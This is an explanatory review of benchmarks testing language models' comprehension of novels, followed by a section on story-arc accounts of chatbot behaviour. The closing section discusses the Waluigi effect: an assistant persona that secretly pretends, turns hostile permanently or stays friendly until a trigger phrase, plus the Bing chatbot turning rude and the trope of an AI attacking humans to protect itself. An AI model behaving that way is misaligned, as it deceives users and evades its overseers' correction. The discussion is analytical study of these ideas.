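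Llama 3.1 did worse with the novel than without it. For texts over 100,000 tokens, its explanations included almost none of the clues, so it seems to have failed mostly because it didn't find the evidence. Xu and colleagues also gave the models only the relevant facts from each book. Every model then got some questions right that it had missed with the full text, but the models also missed some that they had answered correctly with the full text. Facts can be hard to interpret without the story around them, as the quotations in FABLES were.

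### Counting kisses and finding sentences

If the source of a question predicts a model's score better than scope, dispersion and depth do, the type of question probably matters a lot. *NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on this for novels. Its annotators, mostly English literature students, wrote 2,305 questions about 89 novels they knew well. The novels average over 200,000 tokens.

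The scores below are for short written answers, which GPT-4 Turbo marked against the annotators' answers.

| What the question asks about | Questions | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event in the plot | 591 | 66% | 67% |
| A character | 422 | 62% | 66% |
| The time or place of a scene | 264 | 57% | 61% |
| A relationship, or who an alias refers to | 165 | 42% | 36% |
| The meaning of a sentence or symbol | 366 | 32% | 32% |
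| How many times something happens | 463 | 21% | 17% |
| The range of years or places in the story | 34 | 18% | 19% |

Wang and colleagues also sorted the questions by complexity. GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 64% of "single-hop" questions, whose answers depend on one sentence or a few neighbouring ones, but only 33% of "multi-hop" questions, whose answers depend on several paragraphs or chapters. That looks like a large gap between local and global comprehension.

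But more than half of the multi-hop questions ask how many times something happens, such as how often Kitty kisses Walter in *The Painted Veil*. Someone who understood the novel perfectly could easily get the number wrong. Without the counting questions, GPT-4 Turbo's multi-hop score rises to about 49%, judging by the published counts, and the gap shrinks from 31 points to about 15.

The low score on meaning has a similar explanation. Of the 366 questions about meaning, 206 are about minor details. One, for example, paraphrases a line from *A Tale of Two Cities* and asks which chapter contains the original. GPT-4 Turbo got 13% of the minor-detail questions right, compared with 57% to 62% of the other questions about meaning. It was much worse at finding a paraphrased sentence in a very long book than at interpretation.

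Human readers wrote correct answers to 90% of a sample of 100 questions about five novels. They took up to three hours per novel, so they presumably looked things up. Any reader would have to do that to count the kisses in a novel. The models had to answer all of a novel's questions, about 26 on average, in one response, with only a few words for each. This left them little room to search or count step by step.

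#### Evidence after the first 100,000 tokens

Wang and colleagues also found that the models did much worse when the evidence came more than 100,000 tokens into a novel. GPT-4 Turbo wrote correct answers to 54% of questions with evidence before that point and 32% of those with evidence after it. Claude 2.1's accuracy fell from 62% to 31%. Accuracy varied less with the evidence's relative position in the book, which suggests that the number of tokens before the evidence matters more than how close it is to the end of the story.

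Part of this drop occurred because Wang and colleagues cut the ends off novels that didn't fit in GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000-token context window, so the model can't have received the evidence for many of the late questions. In a separate test with no text from any of the novels, it answered 34% of all the questions correctly. Its 32% on questions with late evidence is about what we might expect if it was relying on memory.

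Claude 2.1 had a larger window of 200,000 tokens, but the average novel was longer than that. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well models used the text they received beyond 100,000 tokens.

### Where is everyone, and how much time has passed?

A reader who is following a story should know what has happened, where the characters are and roughly how much time has passed. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models released in 2025 on these three things, using 40 novels of different lengths. The models had to summarise each novel in one sentence per chapter, give the last known location of every character, and estimate how much time passes in the story.

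Writing a human answer key for 40 novels would have been expensive, so the researchers used each model's own answers for comparison. Each model first did the tasks one chapter at a time, and a program combined the results into an answer for the whole book. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely this combined answer matches the one the model gave when it received the full novel.

The table shows how scores changed from novels under 32,000 tokens to novels over 128,000, for the four models that could process the longest books. The last row compares unrelated answers.

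| Model (2025) | Plot summary | Characters' locations | Time passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 to 0.82 | 0.17 to 0.09 | 0.58 to 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.76 to 0.77 | 0.10 to 0.02 | 0.55 to 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73 to 0.72 | 0.12 to 0.05 | 0.55 to 0.63 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.75 to 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.00 | 0.50 to 0.45 |
| Random pairs | 0.24 to 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.24 to 0.35 |

The results only partly support Hamilton and colleagues' conclusion that none of the seven models kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens. DeepSeek V3's summaries of the longest novels were hardly closer to its chapter summaries than random ones, and Gemma 3, a smaller model, did even worse between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. But GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.0 Flash summarised the longest novels about as consistently as the shortest.

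Models scored poorly on characters' locations at every novel length, with none above 0.25 even on novels under 32,000 tokens. Either the models lost track of characters in short books too, or the task allows too many reasonable answers. For example, two lists could differ because one includes a minor character the other omits. Scores were lower on the longest novels, but those probably also have more characters.

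The time estimates don't seem to be a good test of reading, because the models did about as well when given only the title and author. This suggests that they were guessing from general knowledge of novels or remembering the book.

In another condition, the researchers shuffled the chapters, which made the summaries and locations less consistent when the task covered only the early part of a story. This suggests the models made some use of the order of events. But shuffling would confuse a human reader too, and the experiment doesn't show whether the models were worse than people at putting the chapters back in order.

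Agreement between a model's two answers also doesn't show that either is accurate. A model would get a high score if it misread a chapter the same way both times, and would lose points if it misread the chapter in isolation but corrected itself after seeing the rest of the book.

### Would this backstory fit?

LURCH's measures require us to identify the passages a question depends on. This is difficult when the answer depends on something being absent from the book. In FABLES, one reader rejected a claim about *Yellowface* because the event it described never happens, and no passage proves this. If we count the whole novel as evidence, the scope is 100% and no irrelevant text is left, so the formula for dispersion becomes zero divided by zero.

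*PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built around questions like this. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 invented 795 short backstories for 40 characters from 13 books. Annotators who had read the books several times labelled each backstory as consistent with the original story or not.

In one backstory, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, secretly studies an Indian medical text in Goa and becomes an expert on poisons. The annotators rejected it because Faria never shows such expertise in the novel. They accepted another in which he enters the University of Bologna at 12, because it contradicts nothing in the novel and suits his character. A reader needs a good overall idea of Faria to judge either one.

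Yu and colleagues report that 88% of the backstories require evidence from several parts of a book. No single detail contradicts 701 of the 795 backstories, which is also 88%. Most of these 701 fit the book. To be certain that a backstory fits, a reader would in principle have to check the entire story, but in practice someone who knows the character well may be able to tell quickly.

Three new readers gave the right answer for 82% of a sample of 100 backstories, and sound reasons for 79%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right answer for 69%, but sound reasons for only 43%. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 were 65% and 47%. There are only two possible answers, so a model can often be right by luck, as it could on a single NoCha claim.

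The models never received a whole book, so these scores don't show how well they would judge a backstory after reading one. They had to rely on what they remembered from training or on 40 excerpts totalling about 20,000 tokens. The excerpts helped some models but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the full set. With excerpts, models often rejected backstories over minor or debatable inconsistencies. A search program will also struggle to find evidence that Faria knows nothing about poisons, since there is no reason for the book to mention his ignorance.

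Some of the gap may also come from differences in taste. Whether a backstory suits a character is partly a matter of opinion, and even trained annotators sometimes disagreed.

### Plot holes in short stories

If models made errors mainly because of length, they should rarely make the same kinds of mistakes in stories of a few pages. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) tested whether models could notice a contradiction in a short story. The stories are mostly fairy tales, myths and legends from Project Gutenberg and average 731 words, or roughly 1,000 tokens.

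The test uses continuity errors, which are statements that the rest of the story contradicts. Formally, if *F* is the set of everything true in the story, a statement *φ* is a continuity error when *F* without *φ* implies that *φ* is false. Readers may also need general knowledge to spot one. For example, a story might establish that a girl has been blind from birth and later describe her admiring the colours of a sunset, without ever stating that blind people can't see colours.

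To plant an error, a language model divides a story into three acts and picks a moderately important fact from the first. It rewrites the story as if that fact were false, and a program then joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. At least three people checked each result, and Ahuja and colleagues kept 207 of about 300 altered stories. They added 207 unaltered stories, so a model that guesses should be right half the time.

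*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) used the same stories and reported scores of about 53% for Qwen2.5-32B and 63% for o3-mini. Giving o1 and o3-mini more time to reason did not help and sometimes made their results worse. Ahuja and colleagues found that almost all models did little better than guessing on a second set of 200 fairy tales, which averaged 2,703 words.

Plot holes may be hard to find because the question doesn't indicate where to look, whereas a question about Sainsbury Seale at least includes a name to search for. A model looking for a contradiction might have to compare every sentence with every other. At 18 words per sentence, a 731-word story has about 40 sentences and 780 pairs of sentences, a 2,703-word story has about 150 sentences and 11,000 pairs, and a 100,000-word novel has about 15 million pairs.

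A human reader who has formed a situation model of the story already thinks of the girl as blind, so they notice that the sunset is wrong as soon as they reach it, without having to compare pairs of sentences. If a language model misses the contradiction a page later, it probably never formed that picture of the girl or didn't keep it. Mahowald and colleagues described this difficulty with updating.

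The evidence has some weaknesses. Old fairy tales often have odd logic of their own, so a model that reports a plot hole in an unaltered story may have found a real one and still be marked wrong. Plot holes are also hard for people, who regularly miss them in films. The longer stories are all fairy tales, unlike the shorter ones, so length may not be the only reason models did worse on them. All the models tested are now old.

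Ahuja and colleagues also used their best detector on stories that models had written. It found plot holes over 50% more often in the models' summaries than in the human originals, and more than twice as often in the models' modern retellings. The detector makes mistakes, and a summary can seem contradictory just because it omits an explanation. The results still suggest that models can lose track of a short story when writing it as well as when reading it.

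#### Can we blame length?

The plot-hole results make it harder to attribute every mistake about a novel to its length. A story of 1,000 tokens takes up less than 1% of a 128,000-token context window, so a larger window would not have helped. NoCha provides similar evidence, since GPT-4o failed on 29% of pairs for short pieces even when it received only the relevant one.

We can blame length for a wrong answer with some confidence only if we know that the model would have succeeded with less text. In NovelHopQA, the models had already answered every question correctly from the relevant paragraphs. They still got 14% of the easiest questions wrong at 64,000 tokens and 31% of the hardest at 128,000, so the surrounding text clearly causes errors. NovelQA lacks such a comparison, so its low scores could reflect length, awkward questions, missing text or a failure that would also occur in a short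 story.

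## Do newer models, retrieval or training close the gap?

If a model makes mistakes about a novel because it can't find or connect the relevant scenes, a developer could let it take in more text at once and reason for longer before it answers. The developer could also have it search the book instead of reading it from start to finish, or train it on questions about other novels.

Newer models, retrieval and training have all raised scores, but mainly on questions that ask for a particular fact or event. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, answered about 80% of such questions correctly with an entire very long novel in its context window. There is much less evidence of progress on questions that depend on widely separated parts of a book.

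### Giving the model the whole book

*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,124 questions about 103 novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese. The Chinese novels average over 320,000 tokens. The English ones average over 250,000, about twice the length of the books in NoCha.

As in NarrativeQA, the questions came from summaries, but a language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote them. It received part of a novel's page on Wikipedia or its Chinese counterpart, Baidu Baike, along with matching passages from the book, and wrote a short answer to each question. A second model checked the answers on the web. Du and colleagues also dropped questions that few people seemed likely to ask, judging by the number of Google results for the questions' keywords.

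To limit contamination, questions were removed if at least one of four leading models answered them correctly without the book. Together, the filters cut the number of questions from 11,584 to 1,124. No model then scored above 12% without the book. In a manual check of 100 questions, 95 were free of errors.

Removing everything a model could remember may also have changed what the test measures. The ending of a well-known novel is easier to remember than a minor incident, so the surviving questions probably lean towards details. DeepSeek-R1's instructions asked for questions that combine several pieces of information, but allowed these to come from different parts of one passage. One published example asks what happens, after Toad confesses to the engine driver, that lets him escape. The answer is that the train passes through a tunnel, which a reader could learn from that episode alone.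 (The paper lists the question under *Oliver Twist*, but Toad is in *The Wind in the Willows*.)

The table shows results for models with million-token context windows, which could hold every book. The two search methods are explained below.

| Model (2025) | One search | Repeated search | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.1% | 53.6% | 72.5% |
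| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 43.5% | 52.9% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |

The other models' whole-book scores were very low, mostly because their context windows were too small. Du and colleagues counted a question as a failure if the book didn't fit. Claude Opus 4, with a window of 200,000 tokens, scored 14% on the full set but 74% on the roughly 210 questions whose books fitted. Qwen3 scored 0% because none of the novels fitted into its window of 32,000 tokens.

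Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as accurate on the full set as on the shorter novels, while GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash became less accurate as the books got longer. Because the full set includes the shorter novels, this comparison would understate any decline on the longer ones. Only 165 questions concern books under 128,000 tokens, so a difference of a few points could also be due to chance.

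Gemini 2.5 Pro got a fifth of the questions wrong. If its accuracy is steady as novels get longer, it would have missed about as many on a novel of ordinary length, so the extra length doesn't explain the errors. Faulty questions will account for a few of them, but probably not most.

### Reasoning before answering

Three of the models answered both with and without writing out their reasoning first. Claude Opus 4 scored a lot higher when it reasoned first, but much of the gain came from putting its answers in the required format. The models had to put each answer between two tags, and a program marked only what it found there. The last column below is calculated from the published figures, assuming that answers the program couldn't find counted as wrong.

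| Model (2025) | Reasoning first | Correct | Answer not found | Correct when found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 64.9% | 12.4% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | 74.3% | 1.4% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 53.8% | 26.7% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 55.2% | 26.2% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 68.0% | 0.0% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 72.5% | 0.3% | 73% |

Reasoning seems to have added only one to five points, but a question about Toad and the tunnel gives a model little to reason about. Reasoning may matter more for NoCha's claims, many of which combine several events. *CLIPPER* reports that o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, scored 67.4% on NoCha, the highest score at the time. GPT-4o had scored 56%. The two models differ in more than reasoning and may not have attempted the same pairs, but the rise is larger than any in the table once we allow for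 missing answers.

### The same story at different lengths

Fiction.liveBench tests the effect of length more directly. It uses stories from Fiction.live, a site where people write and discuss fiction. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the benchmark has 36 questions about 30 stories. To answer the questions, a model must follow the order of events, work out what characters know or believe, and infer what the text only implies.

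Each story comes in several versions, ranging from nearly the shortest possible to the original, and every version keeps the key details. For example, a ten-page version of *The Tainted Cup* might keep the vial in Aristan's chest, Nusis's failure to identify it and the explanation of what it was. If a model could explain the vial from those ten pages but not from the novel, it would be able to connect the details, and its failure on the novel would be due to the additional text.

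But shortening a story both removes irrelevant text and brings the relevant scenes closer together, so the test can't separate the effects of the two. It also means someone has already picked out the important details, as in HELM's version of NarrativeQA.

The test also has only 36 questions, so each is worth 2.8 percentage points, and a model that got 27 right would have a 95% confidence interval from about 59% to 86%. The test could detect a sharp drop in a model's accuracy on long versions, but it is not much use for ranking models that all do fairly well.

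### Searching once or several times

Du and colleagues tested the simplest version of retrieval by cutting each novel into 512-token pieces and giving the model the three pieces most similar to the question. All 12 models scored between 43% and 53%. Stronger models did no better than weaker ones, so the main problem was probably that the retrieved pieces didn't contain the right passages.

In the repeated version, the model writes its own search request, reads the three results, and either answers or searches again, up to eight times. Claude Opus 4's score, with reasoning, rose from 48% to 65%. Of the questions that no model could answer after one search, 73% were answered by at least one model after several.

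Repeated search helps only if a model recognises that it doesn't know the answer yet. Suppose that after each search it gives the right answer with probability *a*, gives a wrong one with probability *e*, and otherwise searches again. With one search, its accuracy is *a*. With no limit on searches, and if each search is independent of the last, its accuracy is

*a* + (1 − *a* − *e*)*a* + (1 − *a* − *e*)²*a* + … = *a* / (*a* + *e*)

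Two models that each score 45% after one search could then end up with very different scores. A model that answers wrongly 15% of the time and searches again the other 40% would eventually reach 75%, while one that answers wrongly 45% of the time would reach only 50%. This assumes that searches are independent, which real ones aren't, but models that gave a smaller share of wrong answers after one search did tend to do better with several. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 49% to 40% when it could search repeatedly.

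Even when it could search the book repeatedly, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19 points lower than when it had the whole text. For a model that handles long texts well, missing relevant passages hurts more than reducing distraction helps. In 2024, GPT-4o also scored lower on NoCha with excerpts than with whole books, though the gap was smaller.

### Searching with an outline of the plot

A search program looks for passages that resemble the request, so it may miss related scenes in a novel that have few words in common. *Storyline Trees* (Ou and Lapata, 2026) gives the model a map of the plot to help it decide where to look next.

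A language model first divides each chapter into scenes, starting a new one when the time, place or focus changes. It gives each scene a title, a synopsis and a note on its significance. It then uses the full list of descriptions to write the book's main storylines and break them into more specific ones, over four levels.

To answer a question, the model first looks at the 20 scenes that best match it, alongside the tree. It then either answers or picks a storyline and searches again using that storyline's title. It can do this up to ten times. For example, a question about the reagents key might lead the model to a storyline about Blas blackmailing a rich family, and from there to chapters that a search for "key" would miss.

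The results below are for Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025. In Tree of Agents, an earlier method, copies of a model each read one part of the book and exchange what they find.

| Method | DetectiveQA | NovelQA | LiteraryQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The book, cut to fit the window | 33.7% | 51.8% | 60.2% |
| Tree of Agents | 38.8% | 58.1% | 68.1% |
| Storyline tree | 40.3% | 60.3% | 69.2% |

The DetectiveQA scores are far below the 82% that Claude 3 Opus got in 2024, partly because Ou and Lapata removed the multiple-choice options. Scores with the tree were seven to nine points higher than with the book alone, but only one or two points higher than with Tree of Agents. They also tested a smaller Qwen3 model using repeated search without a tree. Adding the tree raised its scores by 2.5 points on DetectiveQA, one on NovelQA and six on LiteraryQA.

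The tree is limited because a model has to build it, and the model describes each scene after reading only that scene's chapter. When it reaches the chest, it has no reason to note that the vial might not be a key. It could correct this when it writes the storylines, but it writes them from synopses, which may have left out the vial. Summarising a book in pieces has the same weakness.

### Reading again

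A model that reads a long text in order while keeping notes has a similar problem, because it has to take notes before it reaches the later text that shows which details matter. *MemReread* (Ji, Weng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the model go back to the beginning.

The model reads the text in chunks of 5,000 tokens and updates a short memory after each one. At the end, it checks whether the memory is enough to answer the question. If not, it writes a more specific question about what is missing, rereads the entire text to answer it, and adds the answer to its memory. It can reread up to three times.

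Someone reading *The Tainted Cup* to find out why Nusis was killed might ignore the chest in Aristan's house the first time. After learning that the killer wanted a key, they could reread the book to find out where the key came from.

Ji and colleagues tested a small, four-billion-parameter model on questions about Wikipedia facts placed in texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. It averaged 58% with rereading and 47% when they removed the rereading step. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, averaged 57% without this method. At a million tokens, the small model scored 45% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 26%.

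These results are encouraging for a method that addresses the problem of early clues. But each Wikipedia passage states its fact plainly, and the surrounding text is irrelevant. A novel's early clues are often ambiguous, and rereading could help only if the model first generated the right question.

### Learning to keep notes

In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to combine search with note-taking. The model can search a book by meaning or exact words, read any range of lines, and write notes on what it has found and what to try next. Its context window holds at most 20,000 tokens. When the window fills up, everything except the notes and the most recent steps is removed.

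Models didn't take useful notes without training. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, never wrote one in the test. GLM-5.3, a leading open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced no valid notes in 12,000 trial runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore took GLM-5.3's successful searches, had it add notes to them afterwards, and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate about 6,000 of these annotated searches. They then trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a higher reward.

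Part of the reward was for the right answer and part for valid notes. Another part was for stating an appropriate level of confidence. If *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *p* is the model's stated confidence, this part is proportional to

1 − (*Y* − *p*)²

A model that is 90% confident scores 0.99 if it is right and 0.19 if it is wrong, while one that is 30% confident and wrong scores 0.91. When the trained model reports low confidence, it goes back to an earlier note and tries again.

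The table gives scores on 4,708 questions, including 37 from SagaScale that don't have their own column.

| Model and method (2026) | LiteraryQA | NovelHopQA | NovelQA | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, search and notes, untrained | 35.2% | 29.1% | 39.8% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, search and notes, trained | 70.2% | 72.8% | 64.9% | 67.8% |
| GLM-5.3, search and notes | 71.2% | 43.4% | 72.1% | 69.3% |
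| GLM-5.3, whole book | 76.6% | 75.8% | 71.9% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.5, whole book | 51.0% | 54.0% | 67.0% | 56.7% |

Training nearly doubled the small model's score. Some of that improvement will come from learning what answers to LiteraryQA and NovelHopQA look like, since the model trained on other questions from both. But it didn't train on NovelQA, and its score there still rose by 25 points.

The notes contributed less than the title suggests. The trained model scored 59% without carrying anything from one window to the next, compared with 30% before training. Notes added eight points, and going back after a doubtful answer added one. By the end of training, the model gave low confidence to only 30% to 40% of its wrong answers, so most of them did not lead it to try again.

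GPT-5.5's scores are surprisingly low, and I would not read them as a measure of how well it understands novels. When it used search, it answered in the required form only 21% of the time, and correcting for this raised its score from 13% to 57%. Similar problems may have affected its score when it was given the whole book. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on no more than 100 questions from each dataset.

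Companies are starting to build note-keeping into their products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature of the company's coding tool that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier context windows, instead of repeatedly compressing everything into one summary.

### Training on claims about novels

Training a model to judge claims about novels requires thousands of claims with known answers, and the claims in NoCha cost about $1.70 each to write. Having a model write the claims from a whole book works badly. *CLIPPER* reports that only 27% of 52 claims Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote this way were free of faults such as duplication or citing the wrong chapters.

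The researchers solved this by shortening each book first. Claude outlined each chapter, which reduced the average book from 90,000 tokens to fewer than 9,000, and GPT-4o summarized the whole book. Claude then picked two or three events from one or more chapters and wrote a true claim, a false one and an explanation that cited the chapters. The researchers checked 66 claims and found no faults in 83% of them. Each claim cost about five cents.

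Researchers made 19,000 claims about 479 old novels and trained three small models on most of them. During training, the models saw the full book rather than an outline. On claims made the same way about books not used in training, pair accuracy rose from 28% to 76% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 51% to 74% for Qwen2.5 7B.

The gains on NoCha were much smaller. Llama rose from 16.5% to 32.2% and Qwen from 24.1% to 32.4%, where guessing would get 25%. If errors are independent, a model that gets 32% of pairs right judges only about 57% of single claims correctly. Llama started below chance, so part of its improvement may come from no longer giving both claims in a pair the same answer, rather than from understanding more of the book.

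The models seem to have become good at judging the kind of claim that an outline supports, but many of NoCha's claims are not of that kind. The improvement also didn't carry over consistently to other tests. After training, Llama gained one point on NarrativeQA and lost one on ∞Bench.

Claims that combined chapters were also less useful for training than claims about one chapter. The researchers trained separate copies of a model called ProLong on each kind, and the copy trained on single-chapter claims did slightly better on both. They suggest that models this small can't learn the more complex reasoning. Training on long texts did help, as the copy trained on claims about novels scored 32% on NoCha, compared with 24% for one trained on claims about very short stories.

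Broader training on long texts doesn't guarantee that a model will understand fiction better. Ou and Lapata tested QwenLong-L1.5, which had extra training for long documents. It scored 45% on NovelQA, while a closely related Qwen3 model without that training scored 49%. On the other two tests, QwenLong-L1.5 was only about one point ahead.

### The strongest models of late 2026

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first for general ability and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. There appear to be no published scores for any of the three on novels they couldn't have seen in training. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-5.3 don't show how well these three would do, because both are weaker models.

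Developers have mostly published results on artificial tests. One is MRCR, which *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia) describes as a harder version of the needle-in-a-haystack test. The model receives a long invented conversation in which a user asks several times for the same thing, such as a riddle about cars. It then has to reproduce a particular one, such as the sixth riddle. The other riddles are on the same subject, so the right one doesn't stand out as the planted sentence does in a needle-in-a-haystack test.

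In September 2025, no model that Mai and Attia tested scored above 26% on MRCR. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96% on those of up to a million. The two versions of the test may differ in difficulty, but the improvement is still large. However, each answer is a single passage to copy, so a model can get a perfect score without connecting any two parts of the text.

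GraphWalks comes closer to testing connections. A model must follow links from one point to others in a long list. According to the website Agentpedia, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 reached an F1 of 91 at 256,000 tokens and 79 at a million in June 2026. Combining scattered information apparently still got harder as the input got longer, even when every piece was explicit.

### Which questions have become easier?

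Models have improved at answering questions about whole novels. GPT-4 Turbo got about 47% of NovelQA's 2,305 questions right in 2024, and GLM-5.3 got 72% of them right in 2026. The 2024 test had harder conditions, which explains some of the difference. GLM-5.3 is still well below the 90% that human readers scored on a sample.

Ou and Lapata give the most useful breakdown by question type. On NovelQA questions that depend on one sentence or a few neighbouring ones, a small Qwen3 model answered 66% correctly with a storyline tree and 57% with Tree of Agents. On questions that depend on several paragraphs or chapters, it scored 30% with the storyline tree and 31% with Tree of Agents.

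Many questions in the second group ask how many times something happens, which a map of the plot can't be expected to help with. Even if we assume that all the counting questions belong to that group and remove them, the scores are only about 41% and 40%. The tree made it easier to find a single scene but barely helped with questions that required several scenes.

The gap has therefore narrowed most clearly between answering local questions about short texts and answering them about very long ones. o1-preview's score on NoCha suggests that global questions may have become easier too, but the newest models' results aren't broken down to show by how much.

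## What do story-arc accounts say about long conversations?

A chatbot's reply continues a text made up of the company's instructions, the user's messages and the chatbot's own earlier replies. Models learned to continue text partly from stories. According to story-arc accounts, if a conversation begins to resemble a story, a model might therefore continue it as one, even if that means changing how the assistant behaves.

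Of the main texts behind story-arc accounts, only Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) relies on plot for its central argument. The others are mostly about which character a model plays and mention plot briefly. Claims about plot also differ in how much of the conversation they require a model to track.

### Why would a model treat a conversation as a story?

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Researchers call the result a base model. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe it as a probability distribution

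*P*(*w*ₙ₊₁ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ)

where *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the tokens so far and *w*ₙ₊₁ is the next one. To produce a reply, software draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats.

A developer can turn a base model into a simple chatbot by putting a short passage before the user's first message. The passage introduces a dialogue with a helpful assistant and gives some sample exchanges, like the opening of a play script. The most likely continuation is then what such an assistant would say next.

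Predicting what people will say or do requires some representation of what they want and know. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a short story completed by one of Anthropic's base models. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. He secretly wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference.

Writers of both fiction and non-fiction also leave out most irrelevant details, according to *The Bleeding Mind*, an essay on how models differ from the people they imitate. A model can therefore learn that any detail in a text probably matters. In the essay's example, Alice thinks there are eggs in the fridge and Bob thinks there aren't. Alice can't read Bob's mind, but a model can use his thought to predict that she is about to be surprised. The essay compares this to Chekhov's gun, the principle that a gun shown early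 in a play should go off later. A model might likewise treat a user's passing remark as important and return to it later in the conversation.

### Simulators and role play

In September 2022 a writer known as janus argued that a base model is a kind of simulator. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Janus' Simulators* (2023) that a base model only continues text, though the text may include characters who pursue goals, follow orders or answer questions. He says earlier writers on AI had expected the systems themselves to do these things. In one of Alexander's examples, a user got a bad answer to a question, then a good one after asking how a super-smart AI would answer it.

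Janus mainly argues that a model shouldn't be confused with the characters it simulates. Janus mentions plot only in passing, for example when saying that a model may put obstacles in a character's way for the sake of the story.

Shanahan and colleagues develop a similar view, which they call role play. They compare a chatbot to an improvising actor who has no script and has not settled on a single character. Suppose a chatbot plays twenty questions and says it has thought of an object. If the user gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers so far. If the user regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think the chatbot's character is likewise unsettled at first and becomes more definite as the conversation rules out alternatives. The user's messages can also move the character far from the one the developer intended.

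Shanahan and colleagues say that the training data supply "a rich trove of narrative structure" as well as characters. Their examples are the rejected lover in a love triangle and the AI that attacks humans to protect itself. Both stock roles come with a plot, but Shanahan and colleagues don't claim that a model follows that plot to its end. They also limit their account to base models and say that the effect of further training is unclear.

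### The Waluigi effect

Nardo argues that a well-behaved character is liable to turn into its opposite and stay that way. Nardo calls this the Waluigi effect, after the spiteful counterpart of the hero Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games.

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot that hates croissants, and starts the text with a dialogue in which Alice tells Bob that he hates them and Bob agrees. Someone who read this on the first page of a novel might suspect that Bob secretly loves croissants and will end up leading a revolt against the breakfast police. Nardo thinks that a model also gives some weight to this second Bob, for three reasons:

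- Rules tend to appear in texts where someone breaks them. This applies outside fiction too, since a forum that bans talk of pink elephants has probably had some.
- Describing a character's traits takes a lot of information, but reversing them takes very little.
- Most stories have an antagonist, who is often the hero's opposite. In *101 Dalmatians*, a kind couple who love dogs soon meet Cruella de Vil.

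The point about reversing traits is only about character. The antagonist argument is about plot, but it doesn't explain why one character would change, since the couple don't turn into Cruella. To explain that, Nardo adds that the assistant may have been pretending all along.

A character who is only pretending to be polite can give polite replies indefinitely, so those replies don't show that the politeness is sincere. But one openly hostile reply rules out a sincerely polite character, and the model should then stay hostile. As evidence, Nardo cites published conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot became rude or rebellious and never became friendly again.

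#### Does good behaviour count as evidence?

Readers objected in the comments that friendly replies make the pretender less likely. Suppose a model starts with equal weight on a sincere character, who is always friendly, and a pretender, who is hostile in half of their replies. After *n* friendly replies, the probability of the pretender is

1 / (2ⁿ + 1)

At the start of the conversation, the chance of ever seeing a hostile reply is only 50%, and it would most likely come early. After ten friendly replies, the chance that the character is hostile is 1 in 1,025. After 29, the chance that the next reply is hostile is about one in a billion.

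Other commenters answered that a model's memory is limited. If its context held only the last ten replies, the probability of the pretender would never fall below 1 in 1,025. A hostile reply would eventually come, and if the pretender stayed hostile once exposed, the change would be permanent. The limit matters less for conversations of moderate length, because sixty messages averaging 200 words come to about 16,000 tokens, which fits easily in the context windows of current models.

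Nardo conceded that the change is not inevitable, but argued that training would already have removed pretenders who reveal themselves at random. The remaining ones would behave perfectly until a particular phrase triggered them. A long friendly record would then not make a pretender less likely, and the outcome would depend on whether the user said the phrase.

*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* (2023) disputes another part of the argument, the claim that training a model to have a good trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. It argues that this shouldn't happen with a simple trait if the training data already contains both the trait and its opposite.

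### Persona selection

Marks and colleagues' account is mainly about character. They propose that a model learns to simulate many personas during pre-training, each a character with its own traits and aims. In post-training, developers reward the replies they want, which selects and refines one persona, the Assistant.

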